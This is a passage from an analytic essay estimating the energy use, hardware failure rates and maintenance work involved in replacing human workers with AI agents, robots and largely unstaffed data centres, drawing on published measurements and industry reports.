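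One kilowatt is therefore about twice what a humanoid draws in light work and about right for heavy work. These power figures are manufacturers' claims or third-party listings, and most come with no description of what the robot was doing. Chargers also lose perhaps a tenth of the electricity, but the battery powers the robot's onboard computer too, so adding data-centre computing counts some of the computing twice.

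A more serious problem is pace. Running energy per worker depends on how much power the robot draws and how fast it works, compared with a person:

watts per worker = robot's power draw × (2,000 ÷ 8,760) ÷ pace

If Figure 03 robots worked at a human pace, they would need 105 watts per human worker replaced, well under Binder's 250 watts. At a quarter of that pace, they would need 420 watts. Battery capacities support the assumption that a robot draws 1 kilowatt, but they don't show how fast it works, or whether it does as much work as a person.

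The number of hours a robot works each day hardly affects this sum, because a robot that works twice as long also draws power for twice as long. It does affect how many robots an industry has to build. Agility Robotics wants the next version of its warehouse robot to work more than 20 hours a day (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). Twenty hours every day is 7,300 hours a year, or 3.65 full-time jobs, close to the four people per robot that Binder assumes. Reaching that target every day for years would take very reliable hardware.

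Charging is unlikely to prevent a robot from working most of the day. Figure's 2-kilowatt charger needs at least 70 minutes to refill its robot's battery after five hours of work, which leaves about 19 working hours a day. Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes.

### Tomlinson's comparison of writers and illustrators

The best-known direct comparison of people with AI systems measured carbon emissions. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) compared people with ChatGPT and BLOOM at writing, and with DALL-E 2 and Midjourney at making pictures. They found that the AI systems emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page of text than people did, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image.

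According to Anthropocene's *Should we let AI take our jobs … if it generates less carbon?*, researchers estimated an artist's emissions by multiplying the time needed to make an image by the average emissions of a person in the artist's country. An American artist emitted 2,900 times as much as Midjourney, and an Indian artist 370 times as much. Both artists make the same kind of picture, so most of the difference between them comes from how Americans and Indians live.

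This is the widest human boundary short of including childhood. For text, Anthropocene reports that a US author has more than a thousand times the impact of ChatGPT. If emissions are roughly proportional to energy, replacing an American's 9,300 watts with the body's 100 cuts that ratio to about eleven. But the comparison counts only the hours spent writing, and the writer also uses energy outside working hours. Attributing the whole year's energy to 2,000 hours of work multiplies the human figure by 4.4. The AI uses less energy either way, but the margin could be anything from ten-fold to several thousand-fold.

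Tomlinson defended comparing AI with a human. AI uses far more energy than ordinary office software, and he told UC Irvine (2023), his university, that "if you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck". But he thought a human was the fair comparison because AI was doing the job of a human collaborator. This is reasonable for a page that somebody would otherwise have paid a writer for, but less so for text that nobody would have written without AI. The paper excludes such rebound effects and job losses, and says that AI can't substitute for people in every task.

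The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested AI systems that produced a single page or picture per request, which is a small part of most jobs. Replacing a worker means carrying out long tasks with many steps.

### Energy per prompt

Google has published the most detailed figure for ordinary chat. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang, Patterson and colleagues (2025) measured the company's own servers and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this and the rest of the server used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept in reserve and the data centre's overhead, such as cooling, used about 0.02 Wh each. A narrower method used in some earlier studies gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. The choice of what to count therefore changes the machine's figure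 by a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 100 for the human's.

Other estimates are close to Google's. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka, Choukse and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modelled large models running in efficient data centres and got a median of 0.31 Wh per query. They think some well-known estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they are based on inefficient operation. They estimate that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times as much energy as a normal query, because they generate much more text and a server can handle fewer of them at once. The study's 2025 preprint lists a measured median of about 21 Wh, converted to H100 chips, for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that answers directly, used 0.21 Wh.

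The median energy per request is a poor basis for estimating total use when a few requests use most of the energy. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the top 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts typed underestimated the total by a factor of 3.4. The error came partly from the skewed distribution and partly from the hidden extra model calls that each prompt triggers.

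Even so, the estimate for a university with 20,000 students was only 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, or 0.1 watts per student. It excludes training and hardware manufacturing. Occasionally asking a chatbot for help is also very far from handing a job over to it, so figures like this can't be used to estimate how much energy a worker-equivalent would use.

### Energy per long task

People who leave most of their programming to AI agents give a better idea of how much energy a machine worker uses. An agent reads files, runs commands and checks the results, calling the model again at each step. The software logs exactly how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes, but AI companies don't publish the energy used per token, so any estimate has to guess that figure.

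Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the electricity used by his own work with Anthropic's Claude Code. His median session involved 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens. He converted tokens to energy using an Epoch AI estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 tokens of input, and assumed that different kinds of token use energy in proportion to their price. This gave 41 Wh for the median session and 1,300 Wh for a typical day, when he runs two or three agents at once for several hours. Couch calls the method napkin maths. As a check, he used Anthropic's revenue to scale his result up to all its customers and got 85 megawatts, which is about what a separate rough estimate of the company's computing would imply.

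Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, used agents more heavily. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he reports that he typed 1,138 prompts over eight weeks, which set off more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were the agent's own earlier work, reread from a cache to avoid processing it again. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy a cached token takes, so Hausfather assumed a tenth of the energy of a fresh one and tried values from 1% to 25%. His best estimate for the eight weeks was 170 kWh (with a range of 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per prompt.

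Averaged over every hour of the eight weeks, 170 kWh is about 125 watts. This is close to Binder's 91 watts of computing, though the two numbers come from entirely different evidence. Couch's 1,300 Wh on each of 250 working days would average 37 watts over a year.

The agreement gives some support to the low estimate, but the agents did not replace either man. Both men still chose the tasks and judged the results, and neither measured how much of a full-time job the agents did. A worker-equivalent needs 125 watts for desk work if Hausfather's agents did as much as one full-time programmer, and 1,250 watts if they did a tenth as much. It needs even more for any tasks that today's agents fail at however long they run.

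*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives reference values of 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent and 2,150 Wh for a developer's day with agents. The last two values come from Couch's and Hausfather's logs, so they are not independent evidence. Bahi calls the agent figures the least certain in the database. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) does support the large gap between chat and agents. It found that programming agents use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat, and that most of the cost comes from what the model reads, not what it writes.

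*AgentStop* (2026) directly measured the energy used by an agent on a set of real software repairs. The agent was based on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small, free model from Alibaba that runs on a user's own computer. A failed attempt used about 3 Wh on average, and an attempt could take up to ten minutes and 60 model calls. This energy use is a fiftieth of Hausfather's figure per prompt, but the model was weaker and the tasks were shorter.

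Any comparison between an AI agent and a human worker should count the energy used in failed attempts. If an agent succeeds once in four tries, each finished repair takes four times as much energy as one run, and someone also has to check which runs failed.

Dividing a person's yearly energy use by 2,000 working hours gives about 0.44 kWh of metabolism per working hour, or 41 kWh of primary energy if we count everything an average American uses. An agent's task that uses 150 Wh of electricity takes about 300 Wh of gas. That is less than the person's metabolism if the task would have taken them more than about 40 minutes, and less than their total energy use if it would have taken more than half a minute. A person who spends five minutes checking the agent's work uses about ten times as much total energy as the agent did.

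None of these estimates for prompts and agents includes training. Bahi also excludes manufacture and idle machines, and notes that idle machines made up 10% of Google's figure. Efficiency is improving fast enough to outweigh some of these omissions. According to Bahi, Google reported that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. But companies could use such savings for longer tasks, so energy per prompt might fall while energy per worker-equivalent stays the same.

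### Whether replacing a worker saves any energy

A worker who loses a job to a machine still eats and heats a home. The worker's energy use continues, except for the commute and perhaps the office, and the machine's consumption adds to it. On this view, it is misleading to subtract a machine's 340 watts from a person's 2,300 and call the difference a saving.

The objection is right about automation in a world full of people. If a newspaper has ChatGPT write a page, emissions rise slightly rather than falling by a factor of a thousand, because ChatGPT's emissions are added to those of the writer, who goes on living. The exception is when the switch saves the writer a trip to the office. Tomlinson and colleagues' ratios measure what it takes to support each way of producing a page, and they would poorly predict how a country's emissions change when it switches from one to the other.

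In Cotra's thought experiment nobody is alive, so there are no former workers to feed, and only the machines need upkeep. The energy figure for a human worker then serves as a comparison with staffing the same power plants and factories with people. The industry would have to support those people in some form, from childhood through old age, instead of supporting servers, robots and the factories that build their replacements.

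If machines took over most jobs during the transition while people went on living as they do now, the energy system would have to supply both. At 1 PFLOP/s per brain, replacing each physical worker would add about 680 watts of gas to the 2,300 watts the average person already uses. With 100 times as much computing, it would add more than eight times the average person's use.

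## What running data centres and power plants shows about maintenance

By Binder's figures, a machine that replaces one physical worker uses about 340 watts on average. The number of these machines a data centre would need depends on how often its hardware breaks. Operators of large AI clusters, which are groups of servers that share one task over a fast network, have published records of their hardware failures. All of these clusters had technicians on hand and new parts from factories that people run, so the records show how fast the clusters use up parts, but not whether machines could make those parts without people.

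### How often AI hardware fails

The usual benchmark is Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100 chips. Meta's 2024 report on the run lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) caused 148 of them, and the GPUs' memory caused 72. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), another six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong answer without reporting an error.

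Meta has since published figures from a job twice that size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 figures give a rate of 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server, so the newer rate is about 40% lower. If each server draws 12 kilowatts, as Binder assumes, the newer rate equals about 70 interruptions a year per megawatt.

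Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions on the newer job. GPU memory was the largest cause, at 23%, followed by devices on the server's internal PCIe connections, at 18%. Faulty processors used to be the main cause but were down to 7%, partly because Meta had become quicker to isolate faulty GPUs. Network switches and cables caused 5%, and storage drives 4%. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions, probably because people maintain the pumps and fans well, so the low number doesn't mean that cooling can run without maintenance.

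Other clusters have different weak points. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 855 days of errors on Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. It found memory about 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, almost the reverse of Meta's experience. The comparison excludes one type of memory error because a few defective GPUs produced nearly all of those errors. It also covers older chips. An H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

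Any one network part rarely fails, but a big cluster has so many that failures are frequent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites Alibaba's records, which show that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch fail each month. At that rate an average link would last about 146 years, but a cluster with 100,000 links would lose about two a day. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate in which each link lasts five years and a job on 100,000 GPUs loses its first link within half an hour. That failure rate is about 30 times the one Alibaba measured.

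Training suffers most from these failures because all the chips normally have to work in step. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the rate implied by their smaller job, assuming eight GPUs per server. Restarting takes about 10 minutes, so the cluster would spend only 44% of its time training. They raised this to 80% by letting the healthy groups of GPUs keep training while the broken group restarts. Copies of a finished model can run on separate servers, so one failure stops only a few of them. An AI population that had stopped training new models could therefore tolerate much less reliable hardware.

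### Who does the repairs

Google has automated much of the work of diagnosing hardware faults. Its monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline, and stress tests then run for many hours. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that combines the test results with a map of how the machine's parts connect, and picks out the faulty one from more than 100 replaceable parts. A technician then does the repair, often just by pulling a part out and plugging it back in. The machine is tested again, and if it keeps failing, an expert technician takes over.

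Google has run the fault-detection system for six months on more than 50 clusters. It cut downtime by 18% on GPU machines and 16% on machines with Google's own chips. More than 95% of the parts it flagged were faulty, and it missed fewer than 5% of the faulty ones. But it learned partly from faults that human experts had labelled, and collecting those labels takes many months for each new type of machine.

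Some failures can be fixed without physical repairs. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and cites a study of a 256-GPU cluster where restarts resolved 73%. Operators also remove servers that may have nothing wrong with them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, notes that operators remove servers for slow performance or as a precaution, as well as for confirmed faults. Counts of removed servers can therefore overstate how much hardware has broken.

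A few faults, though, take skilled people a long time to resolve. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case the only visible sign was 32 wrong numbers among the model's 2 trillion. On Delta, one GPU reported memory errors for 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset. AI systems might be good at diagnosing such faults, since most of the work happens on a screen. But someone still has to travel to fibre cables between sites, and *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) lists fibre repair and module replacement among field technicians' jobs.

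### How long a data centre would last without repairs

Suppose that nobody replaces anything and that machines fail at a constant annual rate a. The share still working after t years is then

share working = e^(−at)

where e is about 2.718. Half of the machines have failed after 0.693 ÷ a years.

In the Llama 3 training run, GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days across 16,384 GPUs, which gives a value for a of 9% per year. At that rate, half of the GPUs would still be working after 7.7 years. This estimate counts every interruption as a dead chip, so it's too pessimistic if a software reset could have restored many of those chips.

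Other records give higher rates. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters, and many of these failures needed a repair by the vendor. Failure rates are also higher for whole machines than for single components because, as Wen and colleagues note, one failed component takes the whole machine out of service. A server with eight GPUs, each with a failure rate of 9% a year, has a failure rate of 72% a year from its GPUs alone.

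| Failure rate | Working after 1 year | Working after 5 years | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year (one GPU, Llama 3 run) | 91% | 64% | 7.7 years |
| 24% a year (IBM, low end) | 79% | 30% | 2.9 years |
| 60% a year (IBM, high end) | 55% | 5% | 1.2 years |
| 72% a year (server that stops when one of eight GPUs fails) | 49% | 3% | 1.0 year |

Software that let a server carry on with seven GPUs would move it from the last row towards the first. The model also assumes that failure rates don't change with age, but hardware tends to fail more often when it is new and again when it wears out. For example, most of Delta's worst memory errors occurred during its testing phase. A well-tested cluster might do better than the model predicts for a few years and then do worse.

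All of this assumes that servers fail independently, but they share pumps, power lines and switches. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none caused by GPUs. Three came from the network, two from the file system and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply, and the other two were for maintenance. Excluding maintenance, Delta had an outage about every 143 days. If each had stopped Delta permanently because there were no staff to restart it, its chance of running for a full year would have been about 8%, even though nine tenths of its GPUs might still have been working.

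Loss of cooling can act even faster. Universe Today's *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* describes a 5-kilowatt computing module designed for orbit that would overheat in just under a minute without cooling. Data centres on the ground have more air and water to absorb the heat, but this gives their servers only a little more time.

Engineers guard against shared failures by installing duplicate equipment, as Alibaba does by connecting each server to two switches. A spare helps far more if somebody repairs the unit that failed. If two pumps each fail once a year on average, and either can do the job alone, both will be out of action together about once in 180 years when repairs take a day. Without repairs, the second pump only extends the average time to a complete stop from 12 months to 18.

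A stock of spares would postpone the decline. If a fraction a of the machines fails each year, keeping the whole fleet running for T years takes a × T spares per machine. At a failure rate of 9% a year, one spare GPU for each GPU in use would last about 11 years. Robots would have to install the spares, and some spares, such as batteries and rubber seals, would deteriorate in storage.

### Staff per megawatt

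Data centres employ few people for their size. The first large site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, is due to have "at least" 57 full-time employees, according to Gizmodo. The site's first phase is 200 megawatts (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), so this is 0.29 workers per megawatt. That would provide about 570 working hours a year per megawatt, or eight hours per interruption if interruptions were as frequent as Meta's. Those hours also have to cover security and building upkeep.

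Quartz (2026) points out that the 57 is a contractual minimum. Oracle (2026) claims that its AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people each once operations grow. It has been hiring operating staff for Abilene, where Data Center Dynamics found at least 35 openings for technicians, along with jobs for site managers and a head of physical security.

Meta's site in Louisiana has a similar staffing ratio. Airswift's *8 data center projects in the U.S. creating job opportunities* lists it at 2 gigawatts with more than 500 operating staff, or about 0.25 per megawatt. The plans have since grown, and Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* reports 1,000 permanent jobs. The same article describes a project in Queensland whose backers promise 1,400 jobs, about twice the 700 expected from an industry benchmark. Developers have a reason to overstate local jobs, so the lower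 figures are probably more accurate.

At 0.3 workers per megawatt, robots and their computing would add about 100 watts to each megawatt, or 0.01%. With 100 times as much computing per worker, they would add 0.3%. Energy use clearly doesn't stop robots from maintaining a data centre. But the permanent staff don't do all the work. Fortune's *Inside today’s AI data centers* (2026) notes that AI data centres are never really finished, and that refits regularly bring in waves of short-term workers.

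Power plants vary much more. Their figures below are rules of thumb for large American plants, and individual plants can fall well outside them.

| Site | Permanent staff per megawatt of capacity |
|---|---|
| AI data centre | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Nuclear plant | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Gas plant (combined cycle) | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Solar farm | 0.02 to 0.05 |

A solar farm produces about a quarter of its capacity on average, so it needs 0.1 to 0.2 workers per megawatt of average output. A gas plant needs about as many or somewhat fewer, not counting the crews who supply the gas.

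Some of the work comes round every day and some only once in a decade.

| How often | Data centre | Power plants and grid |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Reset servers; swap failed drives, cables and memory | Match supply to demand; respond to faults |
| Every year or two | Change filters; check coolant and batteries; test backup generators | Refuel reactors; inspect gas turbines; cut back vegetation |
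| Every five to fifteen years | Replace servers, batteries and pumps | Overhaul turbines; replace solar inverters |

The rarer maintenance jobs are often the biggest. A nuclear plant shuts down to refuel every 18 to 24 months, and about a thousand extra workers may come in for several weeks. A robot workforce sized for an ordinary day would be too small for this, unless the robots moved from plant to plant.

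Grid operators plan to have people on duty. North American reliability rules require certified operators in the control rooms and an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. When Covid-19 reached New York in 2020, the state's grid operator had control-room staff live on site so that an outbreak couldn't leave it without them. Much of the second-by-second control is automatic, but people decide what to do when something unexpected happens. A nuclear reactor has fuel for many months, but it shuts down automatically after a serious disturbance, and operators have to restart it. A solar farm with batteries and its own data centre next door would be much easier to run unattended, because it wouldn't need the wider grid.

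People also cause some of the failures. *Generative AI in Data Center Networking* (2024) cites a 2023 survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, in which 39% of data-centre operators reported a serious outage caused by human error. Half of those outages happened because staff didn't follow the correct procedure.

### Microsoft's sealed data centre

Microsoft has tested how servers run when nobody can touch them. In spring 2018 it lowered a steel capsule with 864 servers in 12 racks to the seabed off Orkney, 117 feet down, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. Nobody opened the capsule until after Microsoft raised it in July 2020. Microsoft reports in *Project Natick* that the servers failed at one eighth the rate of a control group on land.

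Microsoft's underwater capsule lost six of its 855 servers (0.7%), while the control group lost eight of 135 (5.9%), according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. The control group's failure rate was about eight times as high. The sealed servers were almost certainly more reliable, but with so few failures, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24.

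Microsoft attributed the difference mainly to the nitrogen that filled the capsule, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to the absence of people bumping into things. The trial changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A data centre without staff could also be filled with nitrogen on land, and robots could work inside it.

Over the two years, the sealed servers failed at an average rate of about 0.3% a year and the land ones at 3%. Both rates are far below the 72% for a server with eight GPUs. If sealing helped AI servers as much as it helped Natick's, their annual failure rate would fall from 72% to 9%, and half of them would last nearly eight years without repairs. Nobody has published a test of this, and Natick's servers were not packed with hot GPUs. The capsule also relied on people ashore for its power and network connection.

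TechSpot reports that Microsoft ended the project to concentrate on data centres on land, even though the results looked good. Part of the reason may be that owners want to replace AI chips every few years, which is difficult in a sealed capsule.

### Robots at work in data centres

The robots that data centres already use mostly carry things, press buttons or look around. Tape libraries have long had machines that move cartridges between shelves and drives, where every cartridge has the same shape and a known place. Meta has a finger-like device that presses the power button on a small computer when someone asks it to remotely, according to *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026). It also has self-driving machines that move heavy racks. According to *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs), Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, sends four-legged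 robots round its halls to look for overheating equipment and alert technicians, who do the repairs.

Meta is also testing robots on the technicians' work, according to current and former employees who spoke to WIRED. A pair of two-armed robots has been handling cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*. Other machines switch servers off and on or reseat components. They are slower than people and work under supervision. tbreak adds that they need time to recharge, have trouble with cables on the floor and can't open doors. An inventory robot that Meta is trying out for inspections can't tell a red warning light from a green one.

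One unnamed technician guessed that these robots could replace up to 80% of some people's work if the trials succeed. Several headlines applied that figure to the technicians' work in general. Meta's spokesperson said the company needs more workers, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.

A research group at Microsoft has shown a robot doing finer work. The robot removed and replaced every connector on a network switch for Nvidia's GB200 servers, according to the group's web page, *CRAFT*. It guides each plug into its socket by measuring the force on the plug. For crowded racks, the group built a tool like a pair of chopsticks that parts the cables while a second arm plugs in the new component. The group gives no figures for speed or for how often a robot damages something, and calls the fully automated data centre a vision for the future.

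Plugging in connectors is a large part of a technician's job, so these demonstrations cover more of the work than they might seem to. But none of them includes mending a leaking coolant pipe, replacing a transformer or repairing the robots. Designers could make the job easier by building servers as sealed cartridges that slide in and out. A fairly simple machine could then swap them, though each swap would throw away more working parts along with the broken one.

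### Data centres in orbit

Companies that want to put data centres in space have to plan for hardware that no technician can reach. So far they have launched prototypes with a single AI chip each, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. UA.News' *Kosmiczny wyścig o sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US regulators allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites, on condition that at least 100,000 are in orbit by November 2035. Google hopes to begin test launches in 2027, according to IBM's *One giant leap for AI*.

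Plans for orbital data centres mostly treat satellites as disposable. According to Universe Today, AI chips go out of date in three to five years, so a company would discard the whole satellite and launch a new one. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, objects that this also throws away good solar panels and radiators, which make up most of the weight. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), he proposes satellites built from modules that robots can swap.

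Turyshev estimates that each megawatt of orbital data centre would need about 70 unplanned or wear-related part replacements a year, and 1.3 to 2 tonnes of spares for random failures. The replacement rate matches Meta's rate of interruptions on the ground, but this is partly luck, because his count includes power and cooling parts and Meta's includes software faults. Planned upgrades would take much more cargo than repairs. Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* reports his figure of 12,000 tonnes a year for a 1-gigawatt system, or 12 tonnes per megawatt. Replacing modules instead of whole satellites would cut the cargo by 43%, but it would cut the cost of each calculation by only 10% because the new chips are so expensive.

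An AI population that no longer needed the latest chips could skip upgrades and launch only spares, but it would still need rockets, launch sites and factories on the ground. Observer's *The Biggest Risk to A.I. in Space Is Sitting on the Ground* (2026) argues that repair times in orbit depend on launch windows, and that the satellites would also rely on a small number of ground stations.

Launches can also stop without warning. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Vulcan rockets could stay grounded for months after one failed on 15 November 2026, and that Falcon 9 launches from Florida had recently paused for at least six weeks. At Turyshev's rate, a 1-gigawatt system would need about 8,000 replacement parts in six weeks, and these would already have to be in orbit.

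## What deployed robots show about reliability and repair

Robots that replace technicians will break down too, and other robots will have to repair them. The energy needed to replace a worker therefore depends on how often a robot needs repair and how long it lasts. Robot makers have begun to publish results from real factories, but they mostly report how much work the robots did and say little about repairs.

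### Figure's robots at BMW

The most detailed public record comes from BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Californian company Figure tested its Figure 02 humanoid in 2025. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot placed three sheet-metal parts on a fixture in each cycle, to within 5 millimetres, and robot arms then welded them. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. Figure reported these numbers itself, although BMW Group repeats them in its own press release.

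Figure's targets were for the robot to finish a cycle in 84 seconds, load all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, and get through each shift without a human having to pause or reset it. Assembly Magazine points out that Figure didn't share how well the robots met these targets, but the totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages 150 seconds per cycle, nearly twice the target. Some of that time may have gone on testing or on waiting for the rest of the line, so the robot may have been faster when it had work to do.

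The trial also provides little evidence of how long a humanoid lasts. The 1,250 hours are less than two thirds of a full-time worker's year, and a robot working 20 hours a day would reach that total in about two months. Figure sent more than one robot to the plant and doesn't say how they divided the hours, so perhaps none of them ran for that long. It has since retired the whole Figure 02 fleet in favour of a newer model.

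The forearm failed most often, which packs electronics and three directions of movement into a small space that easily gets hot. In Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and some moving cables from the wrist. The company describes hardware failures at BMW as "minimal" but gives no count.

### Parcel sorting and inspection

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its Figure 03 robots picking up parcels and placing them on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) reports that the company planned an eight-hour test and claimed to match the human pace of about three seconds per parcel. The robots carried on after the eight hours, and by 64 hours they had sorted more than 80,000 parcels, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64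 hours*.

This is better evidence of pace than the BMW trial, at least for one simple movement. But the test took place in Figure's own building, and the same parcels kept circulating on the belt. techAU noticed the robots sometimes misjudging a grip or dropping a bag, mistakes that mattered less there than they would in a real depot.

VnEconomy's *Robot hình người tự phân loại 65.000 bưu kiện* reports that a robot signalled for a replacement after three to four hours, when its battery ran low. Figure claims the battery lasts five hours. A robot that used the full 2.3 kWh in three to four hours would have drawn between 575 and 770 watts, and one that stopped with charge left would have drawn less. If the robots work at a human pace, this comes to at most about 175 watts per worker replaced, which is below the 250 watts Binder assumes for a robot's body.

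The number of robots is less favourable to Binder's figures. Four robots took turns at a single workplace, which would need 4.4 full-time workers to staff day and night. Each robot therefore replaced about one person, whereas Binder assumes four. Two robots would probably have been enough to cover charging, so the others were mainly a reserve. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports Figure's claim that a robot that gets stuck can reset itself, and one with a fault can leave for maintenance while another takes over. The frequency of these resets and maintenance exits would be a better measure of reliability than the number of parcels.

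Chinese companies have published success rates for robots doing factory work. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes several AgiBot G2 robots that inspected products on an electronics line for six days in June. They handled 17,625 units in just over 64 hours with 99.99% success, or about two failures. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the humanoids sorted parts during the shift, and that their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. At a 98% success rate, the AgiBot robots would have failed about 350 times, or once every 11 minutes. Both companies' reported rates probably come from the manufacturers themselves.

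### What people still do in automated factories

The body shop at Spartanburg was already highly automated before the humanoid robots came. Robot arms did the welding, and driverless vehicles brought nearly all the materials to the line. But a person still had to lift the parts off a rack and put them on the fixture, and Figure 02 took over that job.

People also look after the machines. BMW's engine lines finish an engine or a motor casing every minute, and each welding gun in its body shops makes about 15,000 welds a day. BMW Group's *Predictive maintenance* describes software that monitors this equipment for signs of wear and alerts an employee when it finds them.

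A third kind of work is handling the unexpected. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that Figure 02 did the same task for the whole trial, while the people around it switched between tasks and handled the exceptions. A different part or an unusual position can slow or stop a humanoid. Renault, which has 11,000 conventional industrial robots, has said publicly that human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable, but it plans to have 350 humanoids at work by the end of 2027.

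Lee expects this division of labour to last. He says in his conversation with Cotra that for most factory tasks, a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work more cheaply and reliably than a humanoid, provided a person sets a box of parts beside it. Carmakers are now testing humanoids on this sort of fetching and loading. According to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026), BMW has expanded its tests at Spartanburg and at Leipzig, where a wheeled humanoid called AEON assembles battery modules. None of these trials involves repairing machines, which is harder to automate because each fault may be very different from the last.

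### Lee's case about durability

Lee thinks robots' bodies are as big an obstacle as their brains. He describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals by itself.

His example is Starship's delivery robot, which has spread more slowly than he expected. He can't say exactly why, but he guesses that the company needed time to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that deliveries earned too little to pay for faster growth. Starship's robot is only a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour, whereas a humanoid has dozens of joints that can wear out.

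Lee doubts that anyone can forecast when robots will become reliable enough. He says that ten years ago the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly, and people's forecasts of when it would reach 99.99% were poor. AgiBot's robots have reached 99.99% on one inspection line, but a factory can keep an inspection line nearly the same from day to day, which isn't possible with a city street or a coal mine.

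The recent trials have weakened his argument about short battery life, which matters little when robots can take turns or, like Atlas and UBTech's Walker S2, change their own batteries. The trials don't settle his point about repair, because the companies don't publish how much repair their robots need.

### The dispute over touch

Rodney Brooks makes a more specific argument about hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He is a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built humanoids since the 1990s. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

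His argument starts from how much people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long.

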